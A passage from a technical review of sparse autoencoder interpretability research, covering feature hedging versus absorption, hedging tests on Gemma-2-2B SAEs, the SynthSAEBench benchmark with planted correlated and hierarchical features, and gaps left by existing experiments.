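An SAE wide enough for both features recovered them whether their correlation was positive or negative. Hedging therefore occurs only when the features are correlated and the SAE is too narrow. But if feature 2 occurs only with feature 1, a wider SAE replaces hedging with absorption, the fault in the L-word example. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error and worsens in narrower SAEs, while absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity and worsens in wider ones.

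In a language model, the missing features are unknown, so the test for hedging has to be indirect. The three researchers took trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, added 64 new SAE features, and continued training. If an old feature had been hedging, its direction should lose its component along a new feature's direction once that feature is added. They measured how far the old directions moved within the space spanned by the new ones, and subtracted how far they moved within the space spanned by 64 random directions. The difference was largest for SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer and fell steeply with width, but was still above zero at 65,536 features.

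In one case, a single added feature came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the largest share of its direction responded to the HTML attribute that links to style sheets and other files. This fits the explanation, but confirming that the old direction became more accurate would require knowing the true features.

### A benchmark with adjustable co-occurrence

*SynthSAEBench* lets researchers vary co-occurrence among thousands of features. Its standard version has 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions. It draws correlated Gaussian numbers, one per feature, and activates each feature whose number exceeds its threshold. The threshold sets how common the feature is, and the correlations set which features tend to occur together. Of the planted features, 10,880 form hierarchies like "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever", in which a specific feature can be active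 only if the general one is.

On average, 34 features are active. With random directions at this size, basis pursuit can recover up to about 116 active features, so a decoder with the true directions should have little difficulty. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 features on 200 million activations and scored each SAE feature as a detector of the planted feature closest to it in direction. The Matryoshka SAE did best, with an average F1 of about 0.88. Its first few features have to reconstruct the activation without the rest, which pushes general concepts into those features.

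Logistic probes trained with the true activities as labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Like each row of an SAE encoder, a logistic probe computes a weighted sum and applies a threshold. An SAE encoder could therefore detect most of these features well, so the SAEs' shortfall must come largely from how they learn. Their width also contributes, because 4,096 SAE features cannot represent 16,384 planted features separately. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this ratio because they think SAEs for language models also have fewer features than there are true features to represent.

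Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, found a similar gap with uncorrelated features. They trained Top-K autoencoders to output the planted activities, with the feature directions also learned in training. These networks recovered the activities almost perfectly as long as n was above roughly k ln(p/k), while SAEs trained only on the activations recovered them partially. The near-perfect recovery is consistent with the nearly quadratic lower bound for linear decoding, because that bound requires decoding to work for every combination of features, not just typical ones.

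When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations, the SAEs explained more of the variance in the activations, but their F1 fell slightly. Hedging would have this effect, since a merged feature reconstructs two correlated features better than a pure one does. The ranking of the SAE designs stayed the same.

The difference between reconstruction and recovery was clearest for SAEs that use matching pursuit as their encoder. In the standard version of the test, they explained the most variance but recovered the features poorly. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained even more variance while their recovery got worse. When directions overlap more, a flexible encoder can find a combination of wrong features that fits. The better reconstruction that Vompa obtained with matching pursuit on Qwen3-4B is therefore limited evidence of better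 recovery.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say their data is limited because its features are strictly linear and nobody knows which settings for correlation, hierarchy and number of features would match a language model.

### Untested combinations

Angle, co-occurrence and sample size all affect identification, but these experiments vary them mostly one at a time:

| Work | Angles between directions | Co-occurrence | Training activations |
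|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Opposite pairs, polygons, or no positive cosines | None | Unlimited (theory) |
| *Feature Hedging*, planted features | Perpendicular | Four kinds, for two features | Not varied |
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues | Random | Feature 1 never occurs with half of the others | 100 to 100,000 for 100 features, otherwise 5,000 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Random, then spread further apart | Strength and structure varied | About 200 million |

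None of these tests makes the angle between two directions depend on how often the features occur together, as Elhage and colleagues and Prieto and colleagues found it does in trained networks. Huang's formula suggests that giving similar directions to features that are always active together would make decoding easier if the directions are known, but it could also make the directions harder to learn. If two directions have a cosine of 0.9, an SAE feature halfway between them has a cosine of 0.97 with each, so a test with such directions would have to use support recovery or the correlation of activities instead of cosine similarity.

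The amount of data matters more when features co-occur. In the 500-feature problem of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, a typical feature is active about 100 times. If it appeared with a particular partner 99% of the time, the training data would contain about one example of it without that partner. Apart from that example, a method would have to separate the two by differences in how strongly they are active. None of the four works varies how consistently features co-occur together with the number of activations.

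The experiments also don't cover the case where a researcher fits a k-sparse probe with a thousand labels. They measure whether an SAE or a sparse code contains the right features, not whether a probe selects those features from among correlated alternatives. Their activations are drawn independently, whereas the tokens in a probing dataset often come from the same documents.
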